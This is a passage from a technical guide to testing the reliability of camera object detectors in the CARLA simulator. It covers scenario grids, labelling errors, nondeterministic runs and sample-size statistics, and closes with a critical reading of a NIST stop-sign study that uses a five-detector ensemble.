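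| Study fog, glare or partly hidden objects | Average member entropy, with mutual information alongside | One pass per member | Hidden objects that no member reports |
| Find objects absent from the training data | Mutual information from a deep ensemble, or an out-of-distribution score | M networks, or one pass | Errors that all members share; new objects with familiar features |
| Add a signal to a trained network | Monte Carlo dropout | S passes | Unfamiliar inputs on which all passes agree |
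| Separate ambiguity from ignorance on a small computer | Evidential or random-set classifier, after retraining | One pass | Unfamiliar inputs that still produce strong evidence |
| Limit the error rate in a known, stable condition | Conformal sets, or a threshold from conformal risk control | Almost none after calibration | Changes of weather; poor results in rare conditions |
| Judge errors in position or distance | Learned box variance, or the spread of matched boxes | One pass, or M networks | Objects without a box |
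| Detect missed objects | Number of members that find the object, a second sensor, or a separate alarm network | M networks, or one extra model | Objects that every source misses |
| Compare existing detectors of different types | Spread of separately calibrated scores | One pass per detector | Gaps in shared training data; calibration that fails in new weather |

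## Building scenarios and repeating runs

To judge any of these signals, a tester needs scenes in which the detector sometimes fails and a record of when it failed. A scenario specifies the road, the other road users, the weather and the starting conditions for such a scene. CARLA can produce thousands of scenarios from a short script, but the results are hard to interpret unless the tester makes a few decisions first.

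### From a question to a log file

A test of whether a detector is reliable in fog has to specify an object, a distance and an amount of fog. For example, it can measure how often the detector has failed to report a pedestrian by the time the car is 30 metres away, and how that share changes as the fog thickens. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly 30 metres to stop on a dry road.

The next step is to choose which factors to vary, usually weather, light, occlusion (how much of the object is hidden), distance and object type. A CARLA script sets weather and light with numbers. Occlusion takes more work because a parked van hides a different share of a pedestrian at each distance, so it helps to measure the visible share in every frame. Distance rarely needs separate runs, since a car driving towards an object passes through all the distances. Swapping one 3D model for another changes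 the object type, but it usually changes the size and colour too.

Everything else should stay the same, including the street, the speed, the camera position, the detector's score threshold and the CARLA version. Traffic is the hardest part to hold constant. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians in CARLA can move differently even with the same random seed, and the simulator does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it placed. The sample script in CARLA's bounding-box tutorial tries to add 50 vehicles and silently skips any that fail. A tester should therefore count the road users in each run and script the movements of those that matter to the test.

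The tester also has to define success before seeing any results. If a detector reports the pedestrian once at 45 metres, loses them and finds them again at 20 metres, whether it passes depends on the definition. The test should also include scenes with no pedestrian, because otherwise a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would get a perfect result.

Finally, the script saves the ground truth with every frame. *DRIVETRUTH*, a 2022 data-collection tool for CARLA 0.9.11 by Muller, Man and colleagues, is a useful model of what to keep. It stores the ego vehicle's speed, position, heading, throttle, brake and steering. For every other tracked object, it stores an identity number, class, bounding box, position, distance and relative velocity. A perception test also needs the weather settings, the seed, the detector's raw output and the simulator's frame number, which lets the tester match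 each image to the right labels.

### Labels for things the camera cannot see

The script in CARLA's tutorial selects objects in front of the car and less than 50 metres away without checking whether anything blocks the view, so it also draws boxes around hidden objects. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl, 2025) calls these "ghost" boxes.

The part of the script that exports labels can cause the opposite error. It saves a box only if all four edges lie inside the image, so a pedestrian who is half out of the frame gets no label. A correct detection of that pedestrian then counts as a false positive.

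Objects at the edge of the frame can also produce negative coordinates, which sometimes stretch a box across most of the image. Chaar and colleagues first cut each box off at the image border and delete it if no area remains. They then check the remaining boxes against the image from CARLA's semantic segmentation camera, and keep a box if at least 10% of its pixels belong to the right class, or at least 50% if the box covers more than 70% of the image. A small detector trained on the filtered labels reached 97% precision and 93% recall. This suggests that the labels were consistent enough to learn from, but it doesn't measure how many were wrong.

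The filter has two weaknesses in occlusion tests. It keeps the box of a car hidden behind another car, because the nearer car's pixels belong to the right class. Instance segmentation avoids this. The 10% rule can also delete the labels of partly visible pedestrians. If a figure fills 40% of its box and a van hides four-fifths of the figure, the visible part fills only 8% of the box and the label is deleted, even though the head and shoulders may be in plain view. Cyclists need separate treatment. Chaar and colleagues left out bicycles and motorcycles because their boxes came out as lines.

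Other filters use distance. In *Automatic Vehicle 2D Bounding Box Annotation Module for CARLA Simulator*, mukhlasadib uses a depth camera to remove hidden vehicles and acknowledges that the result is not 100% accurate. Chaar and colleagues found that a depth filter can delete an object whose centre is hidden while the rest is visible. Muller and colleagues keep only objects that a ray from the semantic LiDAR hits, but a small, distant object can fall between the rays.

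A segmentation camera assigns pixels to a pedestrian even when fog has made the pedestrian invisible in the colour image. A miss in such a frame still counts when assessing safety, because the car could hit the pedestrian. It makes sense to report these frames separately when comparing detectors, since no detector could have found the pedestrian in that camera's image.

### Choosing which combinations to run

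A full grid runs every combination of the chosen settings. Five factors at three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and at five levels each they give 3,125. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* averaged about 13 minutes each. At that rate, 243 combinations take about 53 hours, and ten repeats of each take about 22 days. Runs where the car only drives up to a single object are much shorter, so grids like Vassilev and colleagues' 972 stop-sign scenarios are practical.

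In a one-factor sweep, the tester starts from a base scenario and changes one setting at a time. Testing five factors at three levels each takes only 11 scenarios, the base plus two changes to each factor. This leaves time for finer steps, such as 20 levels of fog. But a sweep can't reveal interactions between factors. For example, a detector may work in fog by day and on clear nights but fail in fog at night. Testers often sweep each factor first and then build a grid from the two or three that matter most, although this can miss a factor that matters only in combination with others.

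Random sampling draws every setting from a probability distribution. It scales well to many factors and can give a failure rate, but only for the distribution the tester chose. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 40% of foggy runs and 2% of clear ones. The overall miss rate is 21% if half the sampled runs are foggy, but 2.4% if only 1% are. Drawing fog evenly from CARLA's scale of 0 to 100 would produce far more fog than most cities have. It is often better to estimate the failure rate separately for each condition, then combine the rates using weights from real weather records.

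A failure search uses earlier results to choose the next scenario. The program runs a scenario, scores how close the car came to failing (for example, by its smallest distance to a pedestrian), and tries variations on the worst cases. This can find rare failures for debugging in far fewer runs than random sampling.

However, the share of runs that fail in a search does not estimate the detector's overall failure rate, because the search concentrates its runs where it finds failures. For example, a detector might fail only in dense fog at night when a van hides most of the pedestrian, a combination that makes up 0.1% of the conditions of interest. A search might find this combination after 50 runs and spend the next 150 on it. If 120 of the 200 runs fail, the share is 60%, but the true failure rate is at most 0.1%. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because it may have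 explored the wrong region.

Random variation in the simulator is another problem. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search on a single simulator can favour "flaky" tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. It proposes running each test on two simulators and preferring tests that have the same outcome on both, but this may discard a real failure that only one of the simulators can reproduce. A simpler precaution is to rerun every failure the search reports, since the worst of hundreds of results is probably partly due to chance.

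Scenario languages make these designs easier to write down and share. OpenSCENARIO is a standard file format for describing road users, their manoeuvres and the events that trigger them. ScenarioRunner, a companion tool to CARLA, can run these files, and a script can generate one file for each cell of a grid. Scenic is a programming language for generating random scenes. For example, a Scenic program might specify a van parked somewhere along the kerb and a pedestrian one to three metres behind it, and each run would draw a new scene. Muller and colleagues note that Scenic works with several simulators, including CARLA. With either language, the user must still choose a realistic distribution of scenarios.

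### Ready-made scenarios: Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive

Many CARLA studies use existing sets of scenarios, which usually test a complete driving system. The standard measure is the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

Earlier CARLA benchmarks used long routes, on which several problems could lower the same score. *Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) replaced them with 220 short routes, five for each of 44 situations, so a tester can trace a failure to one situation. A route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100%. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that the systems under test have seen the test towns during training, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity.

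*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes in CARLA 0.9.15. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic but one unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, a sticker on a stop sign or a truck blocking the whole road. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the change. Across seven learned driving systems, each run with three seeds, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8%. This is a relative drop, for which *BLUE* (2026) gives the formula 100 × (changed − original) / original. The success rate of SimLingo, which uses one camera and a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms.

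The changed routes were not impossible. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state completed 95% of them successfully.

Fail2Drive also shows that a tester could easily mistake a driving error for a perception error. When stop signs had altered textures, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognized the signs, but it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as an infraction. On a blocked road, another system, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. When cars were parked at odd angles, TransFuser++ often got the angle wrong but sometimes steered around the car anyway. A study of classifier reliability therefore has to log what the system detected as well as what the car did.

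Some failures came from perception. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, a six-camera system, were more likely to treat deer and zebras, which have visible, human-like legs, as pedestrians. Both systems often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. TransFuser++ also failed to predict bounding boxes for large obstacles that were plainly visible in its LiDAR data, and drove into them.

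### Finding where behaviour changes

A pair of routes can show that a change causes failures, but not how large the change must be. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) presented a method for measuring this in CARLA. They built seven families of scenarios, each varying one measured factor, and ran seven driving systems on them with three traffic seeds per variant.

| Family | What varies | Variants |
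|---|---|---|
| Charger gauntlet | Gap between two parked cars, from 3.64 m to fully closed | 12, of which 4 are blocked |
| Corridor width | Gap between a vending machine and street barriers, from 3.06 to 2.32 m | 10, all passable |
| Machine intrusion | How far a vending machine sticks into the lane, from 0.49 to 0.68 m | 12, all passable |
| Cluttered intrusion | How far a vending machine and two bins stick into the lane, up to 1.09 m | 12, of which 1 is defective |
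| Identity ladder | Type of object, always 0.5 m into the lane | 14, all passable |
| Oncoming flow speed | Time gap for a left turn, set by the speed of oncoming cars | 11 |
| Oncoming flow spacing | Time gap for a left turn, set by the distance between oncoming cars | 11, of which 1 is defective |

Every variant has a label giving the right decision. A corridor counts as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 metres, which allows for the car's 1.84-metre body, its mirrors and some clearance. For the left turns, the label comes from the traffic that actually appeared in each run. If the gap is long enough to cross from a standstill with half a second to spare, the right decision is to go. If it is too short even for a rolling start, the right decision is to wait. Cases in between don't count towards the main score.

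From the runs, Bulat and colleagues estimate two curves for each system. Commitment is the probability that the car attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. The boundary is the point where a curve crosses one half. When results near the boundary are mixed, they fit

P(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(x − x*))]

where x is the gap, x* is the boundary and β sets how sharply the behaviour changes. In the Charger gauntlet, TFv6, a learned system with a camera, LiDAR and radar, had a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84 metres. It almost always stopped when it could not get through, although it also refused 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. SimLingo drove on at every width, including the closed one, but passed cleanly only from 3.38 metres. Between 2.30 and 3.38 metres, it kept attempting gaps that it usually could not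 clear.

Decision accuracy combines both kinds of correct decision:

DA = ½ [P(clean pass, if passable) + P(stop, if blocked)]

A system that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. The driving score, however, can be higher for a system that touches parked cars than for one that stops. At the blocked widths of the gauntlet, SimLingo touched the parked cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

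| Driving system | Average driving score | Decision accuracy | Stops at blocked widths (of 12) | Waits at short traffic gaps (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 12 | 13 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 12 | 6 |
| PlanT 2.0 (best of three versions) | 72.6 | 0.56 | 3 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 11 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
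| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0 | 3 |

The 95% intervals for the expert (0.67 to 0.81) and TFv6 (0.53 to 0.68) overlap slightly. When Bulat and colleagues changed the safety margins used to set the labels, the top two and bottom two systems kept their ranks, but the order of the systems between them changed.

The averages in the table cover only the gauntlet and the two left-turn families, because the others have no variant in which stopping is right. Leaving those out makes the expert look better than it was. In the machine-intrusion family, it hit the vending machine in all 36 runs, although every variant left at least 2.32 metres of free road. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's driving, did the same. Fail2Drive uses an expert driver to check whether a scenario is solvable, and that check would have wrongly labelled the whole family impossible.

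The identity ladder is the closest of the seven to a classifier test. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects, from a traffic cone to a trampoline, at the same distance into the lane with about 8 metres of free road beside them. TFv6 passed 12 of them cleanly every time but stopped instead of passing the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each. BridgeDrive passed the vending machine too late in two of three runs. TransFuser++, SimLingo, HiP-AD and the expert passed every object, and PlanT 2.0 was not tested. The type of object may therefore affect TFv6's decision even when the intrusion is the same, but the objects also differ in size and shape, and four stops in 42 runs are weak evidence. The study doesn't establish whether TFv6 misclassified the objects or recognized them and stopped anyway.

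PlanT 2.0 receives object positions directly from the simulator, so it can't miss or misclassify objects, yet it stopped at only 3 of 12 blocked widths and never waited for a gap in traffic. Much of what these profiles measure is therefore planning. A tester could use the same design for a detector alone by varying how much of a pedestrian is visible and plotting how often the detector reports one. Empty scenes would be the counterpart to the blocked corridors.

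Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, a different simulator. After its whole network was trained further, the robot passed cleanly through every passable gap but no longer stopped at any blocked one. Its average decision accuracy still rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so the loss of this safety-relevant behaviour was visible only in the separate scores for passable and blocked gaps.

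Building the scenarios required several checks. Of 23 candidate objects for the identity ladder, seven passed every calculation but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the physics engine was running. In one cluttered variant, the vending machine fell over before any car arrived. In one left-turn variant, the oncoming cars crashed into each other. Watching a few recordings from each variant would catch most such defects.

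### When the same run ends differently

Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Two of the runs used exactly the same command. The runs were identical until a collision, then diverged.

Repeated runs of the same CARLA scenario can differ. This has been known since at least 2018, when CARLA's *release 0.8.2* described experiments as "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic". Game engines are designed for speed rather than exact repetition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains how small differences arise. A computer rounds the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A game engine divides its work among many processor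 threads, and their order can change from run to run. In the paper's CARLA tests, the paths of cars and pedestrians deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre only when the researchers kept the computer's load at 75% or less and ended each run at the first collision.

A difference of a few centimetres can change the result of a test. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.10.1, with TransFuser++ driving. The number of infractions differed between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31%). At one four-way junction, the car got through safely in some runs but got stuck or hit another car in others. Collisions with vehicles varied most, while collisions with pedestrians did not vary. Part of the variation came from a faulty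 sensor. In one scenario the car drove through a barrier in every run, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions.

Osikowicz and colleagues found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, though they used a different driving system there. They attribute the differences in CARLA to the simulator because the weights of TransFuser++ were frozen. But calculations on a graphics processor can also vary slightly, so the driving system may have contributed.

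Averages over many routes are steadier. According to the documentation of LEAD, the open-source project behind TFv6, driving scores typically differ by 1 to 2 points between repeated evaluations on Bench2Drive and by 5 to 7 points on Longest6 v2, another CARLA benchmark. A one-point lead on Bench2Drive may therefore be due to run-to-run variation.

Variation between runs doesn't affect an open-loop comparison in which every detector receives the same recorded images, but closed-loop tests need repeated runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with 10 runs each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. Connecting the detector through ROS can add more variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists ROS communication delays and the neural network's changing run time among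 the causes of variation for a small mobile robot.

### How many runs are enough

If k of n independent runs fail, the estimated failure rate is p = k/n, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of experiments:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Three failures in 30 runs give an estimated failure rate of 10%, with an interval from 3% to 26%. With 30 failures in 300 runs, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to 7% to 14%. Ten times as many runs make it only about three times narrower. If the count rises from three failures in 30 runs to six when fog is added, the interval for the foggy runs is 10% to 37%. This overlaps the original 3% to 26% so much that the tester can't be confident that fog made any difference.

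For the vending machine in the identity ladder, two refusals in three runs give an interval of 21% to 94% for the refusal rate. Small samples are especially troublesome in large grids. If every combination in a grid of 243 had a true failure rate of 5%, about two combinations would fail at least twice in three runs by chance. The tester should rerun those combinations before trying to explain their failures.

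When no run fails, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure put the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Three successful runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and 12 with a rate as high as 22%. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without one.

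These formulas assume independent runs, and consecutive frames are not independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Such runs of misses also affect braking more than scattered ones do. A standard correction for n frames in groups of m is

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between frames from the same drive. Thirty drives of 100 frames produce 3,000 frames. If ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as about 59 independent frames. With no misses, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.1% for 3,000 frames but 5% for 59. The safest approach is to count each drive once. For measures that need individual frames, such as calibration, the tester can compute an interval by resampling whole drives.

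Running the same scenario 300 times, with the same pedestrian at the same corner, mostly samples the simulator's random variation, so the 1% bound applies only to that corner. A tester who wants a failure rate for foggy streets in general will learn far more from running 300 scenarios once each, with different streets, pedestrians and fog levels.

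## A complete test with five detectors and a stop sign

The stop-sign study by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST combines most of the steps described so far, including an uncertainty signal, a grid of CARLA scenarios and a fixed definition of success. A simulated car drives straight towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). The researchers check whether five detectors report the sign with high scores while the car still has room to stop. They have published their code, so other groups can repeat or change the test.

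The researchers chose a stop sign because a car can't always rely on its map to locate one. An up-to-date map shows most stop signs, but not the temporary ones that appear at roadworks and on school buses. The car's estimate of its own position on the map can also be wrong.

The test is open-loop, so the simulated car keeps the same speed and direction in every scenario, whatever the detectors report. The results therefore show whether a warning would have come in time, but not whether the car would have stopped.

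### How much room the car needs

The stopping distance is the sum of two parts, both in metres:

reaction distance = s × r / 3.6

braking distance = s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction coefficient of the road. Körkortonline's *Distances (reaction, braking, stopping)*, a Swedish page for learner drivers, gives the same braking formula and assumes good tyres and brakes.

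At 48.29 km/h, a car travels 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time. On dry asphalt, with f = 0.75, braking takes another 12.4 metres, for a total of about 25.8. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, the braking distance triples to 37.3 metres and the total is 50.7. The simulated tests all use 25.55 metres, even in rain. The paper doesn't explain the small difference from 25.8, but 25.55 is probably the nearest recorded point, since the distances it reports are mostly 3 metres apart (28.55, 25.55, 22.55).

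The paper describes this as a comfortable stop, but road engineering figures suggest it is closer to an emergency stop. A friction coefficient of 0.75 corresponds to braking at roughly 0.75g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Most cars can reach 0.7g or better in an emergency, while road designers assume only 0.35g, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*. At 0.35g, the braking distance from 30 mph is 86.4 feet (26.3 metres), according to the Texas transport department's *Sight Distance*. Adding one second of reaction time brings the total to about 40 metres.

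The wet-road figure may be too pessimistic. FHWA reports that most vehicles can brake at 0.4g or more on wet pavement, even with bald tyres, and gives 0.22g for snow. With f = 0.4, the formula gives a stopping distance of 36.7 metres. Stopping from 30 mph on a wet road therefore takes about 37 to 51 metres, depending on friction.

The reaction time is also uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues use one second, a value for human drivers, and cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles. Those averages come from *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), a study of trials on Californian roads. They measure how quickly human test drivers took over after the automated system had alerted them to a problem. The lower figure is the mean of 10 takeovers in bad weather, and the higher is the mean of 11 involving other road users. Neither includes the time needed to perceive the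 problem or shows how fast a computer can apply the brakes. Every tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres at 30 mph, so testers should measure the delay of their own system.

### From five scores to a pass or a fail

The five detectors are YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. The YOLO models find and classify objects in a single pass. The other three use transformers, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part. All five were trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs that includes stop signs.

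At each distance, every detector produces a score for "stop sign", and scores below 0.20 become zero. The researchers then calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five scores:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

σ = √{[(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p₅ − μ)²] / 5}

The standard deviation is the uncertainty signal, and the detectors pass if the mean is at least 0.75. Vassilev and colleagues argue that this threshold limits false alarms by requiring strong consensus, while still allowing moderately confident detectors to contribute. They add that thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 are common in research on automated driving.

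In practice, the rule nearly requires all five detectors to find the sign. If four detectors give it 0.90 and the fifth finds nothing, the mean is 0.72 and the group fails. With one detector at zero, the other four must average about 0.94 for the group to pass, and with two at zero, the mean cannot exceed 0.60. A car that used only the best of the five could pass an approach that the group fails.

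The "safety quadrant" combines the threshold with the stopping distance. On a graph of the mean score against the distance to the sign, it is the area where the score is at least 0.75 and the car is more than 25.55 metres away. To pass, the mean has to enter this area and then stay at or above 0.75 for the rest of the approach. The second condition matters because a planner might release the brakes if the score suddenly dropped.

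In the baseline run, the weather was clear, the sun was high and nothing blocked the sign. The mean passed 0.75 well before the car reached 25.55 metres, and it kept rising while the standard deviation shrank. The detectors could therefore recognize CARLA's stop sign under easy conditions, although none of them had been trained for driving.

### Two sets of scenarios

The first set contains 972 scenarios. It runs all 243 combinations of five weather settings, at three levels each, with four arrangements of objects.

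| Setting | Values in the first set |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0, 33.33 and 66.67% of CARLA's scale |
| Precipitation | 0, 33.33 and 66.67% |
| Fog density | 0, 33.33 and 66.67% |
| Direction of the sun | 0°, 120° and 240° |
| Height of the sun | −10°, 23.33° and 56.67° |
| Objects | None; an ambulance in one of two positions; a fire engine |

The paper labels the three arrangements that include a vehicle as low, moderate and high occlusion. But its list of objects places the fire engine behind the sign, where it acts as camouflage, so the labels don't consistently reflect how much of the sign is hidden.

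The second set has 1,056 scenarios and uses the full range of each weather setting. It adds a tree, a pole, two kinds of bush and a pedestrian, each of which can block part of the sign. Other scenarios give the sign graffiti, a low-resolution texture or a patch designed to mislead neural networks.

The paper reports that a "significant portion" of the scenarios passed but doesn't give a number for either set. It describes eight failures, chosen to illustrate particular problems. These cases show how the detectors can fail, but not how often. Even a full count would mainly reflect the mix of conditions in the grid. In the first set, two-thirds of the scenarios have fog and one-third have the sun below the horizon.

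### Fog, low sun and occlusion

Fog density and sun height had the greatest effect among the weather settings. YOLOv8's average score fell as fog increased from 0 to 66.67%, whichever vehicle was present. The vehicles also delayed detection. Vassilev and colleagues present these results only for YOLOv8 but report similar trends for the other detectors. Performance was also worse at longer distances.

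The researchers also plotted the standard deviation for every pair of weather settings, which produced ten charts per detector. For YOLOv8, it was highest with the thickest fog and the lowest sun. This standard deviation probably measures how much YOLOv8's scores varied across all the scenarios that shared the same two settings, since one detector's scores can't show disagreement among the five. A high value could then mean that, on foggy nights, the score depended heavily on something else, such as whether an ambulance was in the way.

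"Low sun" is also ambiguous. A height of −10° puts the sun below the horizon, and the paper describes this setting as night in two cases. In a third case, also at −10°, it attributes the problem to glare from a sun directly ahead. Darkness and glare affect a camera differently, so a tester should use separate settings for them.

### Three failed approaches

The table lists the eight simulated failures that the paper describes. Its distances and scores are approximate.

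| Experiment | Scene | Mean at 25.55 m | Distance where the mean finally passes 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear weather, ambulance | 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| 325 | Night, heavy rain, ambulance | Near 0 | 12.55 m |
| 330 | Daytime, heavy rain, some cloud, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Night, rain, fog and cloud, ambulance | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Full cloud and rain, fog, low sun, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
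| 438 | Clear weather, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | Altered sign, sun at −10° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

#### The parked ambulance

In experiment 117, the weather was clear but a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean was effectively zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only once the car was within 13.55 metres. With a reaction time of one second, the car would travel 13.4 metres before braking and reach the sign at nearly full speed. Even if it braked instantly, it would need 12.4 metres to stop.

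The paper attributes the delay to the ambulance but doesn't report how many of the sign's pixels were visible at each distance. The detectors may have missed a sign that was plainly in view, or too little of it may have been visible to recognize. Counting the visible pixels with CARLA's instance segmentation camera could show which happened.

Three other cases kept the sign equally hidden by the ambulance and added rain, fog or darkness. In these four cases, the mean passed 0.75 at distances between about 11 and 13.5 metres, and those differences are smaller than the usual gap between recorded points. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that combined conditions make the problem worse, but the ambulance seems to account for most of the delay. Bad weather could add little while the ambulance was already preventing detection, so scenes with an unobstructed sign are better for measuring the effect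 of weather.

#### A score that rises and falls

Experiment 325 took place at night in heavy rain, again with the ambulance. The mean rose to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and passed 0.75 at around 12.55 metres. The standard deviation was large throughout this part of the approach.

The paper treats the drop as a loss of consistency, but it defines the consistency rule as applying only after the mean has entered the safety quadrant, which never happened here. A planner with a threshold of 0.75 would not have started braking before the drop, so the drop would not have cancelled any braking. With a threshold of 0.60, the same scores could have made the car brake, release the brakes and brake again within a few metres.

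#### An altered sign in clear weather

In experiment 438, the sky was clear, the sun was high and nothing stood in front of the sign, but the researchers had changed its contrast, texture and colour. The mean stayed around 0.65 from 43.55 to 34.55 metres and then dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres. It recovered to 0.40 at 25.55 metres and 0.70 at 22.55 metres, fell to 0.42 at 16.55 metres, and became reliably high only at about 8 metres.

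The scores of 0.65 and 0.15 occur 3 metres apart, a distance the car covers in less than a quarter of a second. A tester who took one image at 35 metres and another at 31 metres would get very different impressions of the same detectors. Recording the whole approach avoids this problem.

In experiment 842, adding dense fog and a low sun to a scene with an altered sign reduced the mean score at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres from 0.40 to 0.02. But the mean passed 0.75 at 11–12 metres from the sign, compared with 8 metres in clear weather. Which scene was harder therefore depends on whether the tester compares scores at the stopping distance or the distances at which detection becomes reliable.

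### When all five detectors miss the sign

During the sharp drop in experiment 438, the standard deviation became smaller because the detectors agreed more closely on a low score. This is a serious weakness of disagreement as an uncertainty signal, since it can fall when the detectors miss the sign together.

Suppose five detectors give a visible stop sign scores of 0.19, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. Each score is below 0.20, so all five become 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0. The standard deviation would also be 0 if every detector had given the sign 0.92, so a monitor that measured only disagreement would treat the two situations as equally safe.

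Now suppose the car gets closer and three of the detectors find the sign, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, while the other two still report nothing. The mean rises to 0.51 and the standard deviation to 0.42. The uncertainty signal has risen sharply even though the detectors are doing better.

For scores between 0 and 1, the mean limits how large the standard deviation can be:

σ ≤ √[μ(1 − μ)]

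The limit is 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, but only 0.14 when the mean is 0.02. Disagreement is therefore always low when the mean is close to zero, so a low value there is not reassuring. The same limit casts doubt on the paper's claim that the standard deviation was exceptionally wide for almost the whole approach in experiment 842. At 43.55, 28.55 and 25.55 metres the mean was about 0.02, so the detectors must have largely agreed that there was no sign.

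Vassilev and colleagues recognize the danger and describe a low mean with a low standard deviation as a sign of systemic failure. That works in a simulator, where the tester knows that a stop sign is present. On the road, the same low values appear on every street without a stop sign. The car needs other evidence, such as a map or data from another sensor, to tell whether the detectors missed a sign or there was none.

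### Two runs with a real vehicle

The researchers also drove a test vehicle towards a real stop sign, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph. A person standing in front of the sign partly blocked it. A human controlled the vehicle in both runs. The vehicle had LiDAR and radar, but the test used only its camera images.

At 10 mph, the mean passed 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign and mostly stayed above it until about 12 metres. At around 10 metres, it fell abruptly from 0.85 to 0.15 and the standard deviation rose. The mean was back above 0.75 at about 7 metres. The paper describes ten failures in detail, eight simulated and two real, and this is the only one in which the mean entered the safety quadrant and then left it.

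The paper calls this unsafe because a planner might have stopped braking. The concern is reasonable, but a car that resumed braking promptly could still have stopped, because the sign reappeared before the car came within its stopping distance of about 6 metres. The driver had also slowed to around 5 mph during the approach, and at that speed the formula gives a stopping distance of less than 3 metres.

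The 25 mph run was worse. From 39 metres to the stopping distance of about 19 metres, the mean and standard deviation were both close to zero, so the detectors agreed with each other but missed the sign, using images from a real camera. The mean passed 0.75 at about 13 metres. Braking from 25 mph takes 8.6 metres on a dry road, which would leave the car 0.4 seconds to react. With the one-second reaction time used in the study, the car would overshoot the sign by nearly 7 metres.

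These two runs show that sudden drops and agreed misses can happen with real images, so they aren't simply a product of CARLA's graphics. The runs can't show that the higher speed caused the worse result, because there was only one run at each speed and the person may not have blocked the same part of the sign in both. They also don't test the findings on fog, since both were designed around occlusion. The paper goes too far in stating that the road results confirm that the simulated findings "accurately reflect" real-world robustness. Its limitations section more carefully describes the validation as qualitative.

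### How well the design holds up

The researchers judged all 648 rainy scenarios in the first set of 972 by a dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres. With a wet-road distance of 37 to 51 metres, the detectors would have to find the sign earlier. Some of the rainy scenarios that passed would then fail, and those that failed would still fail. The published results therefore overstate how well the detectors perform in rain, but the paper doesn't give the totals needed to estimate by how much. Correcting this may also require simulating longer approaches, since the farthest distance in the paper's case studies is 43.55 metres.

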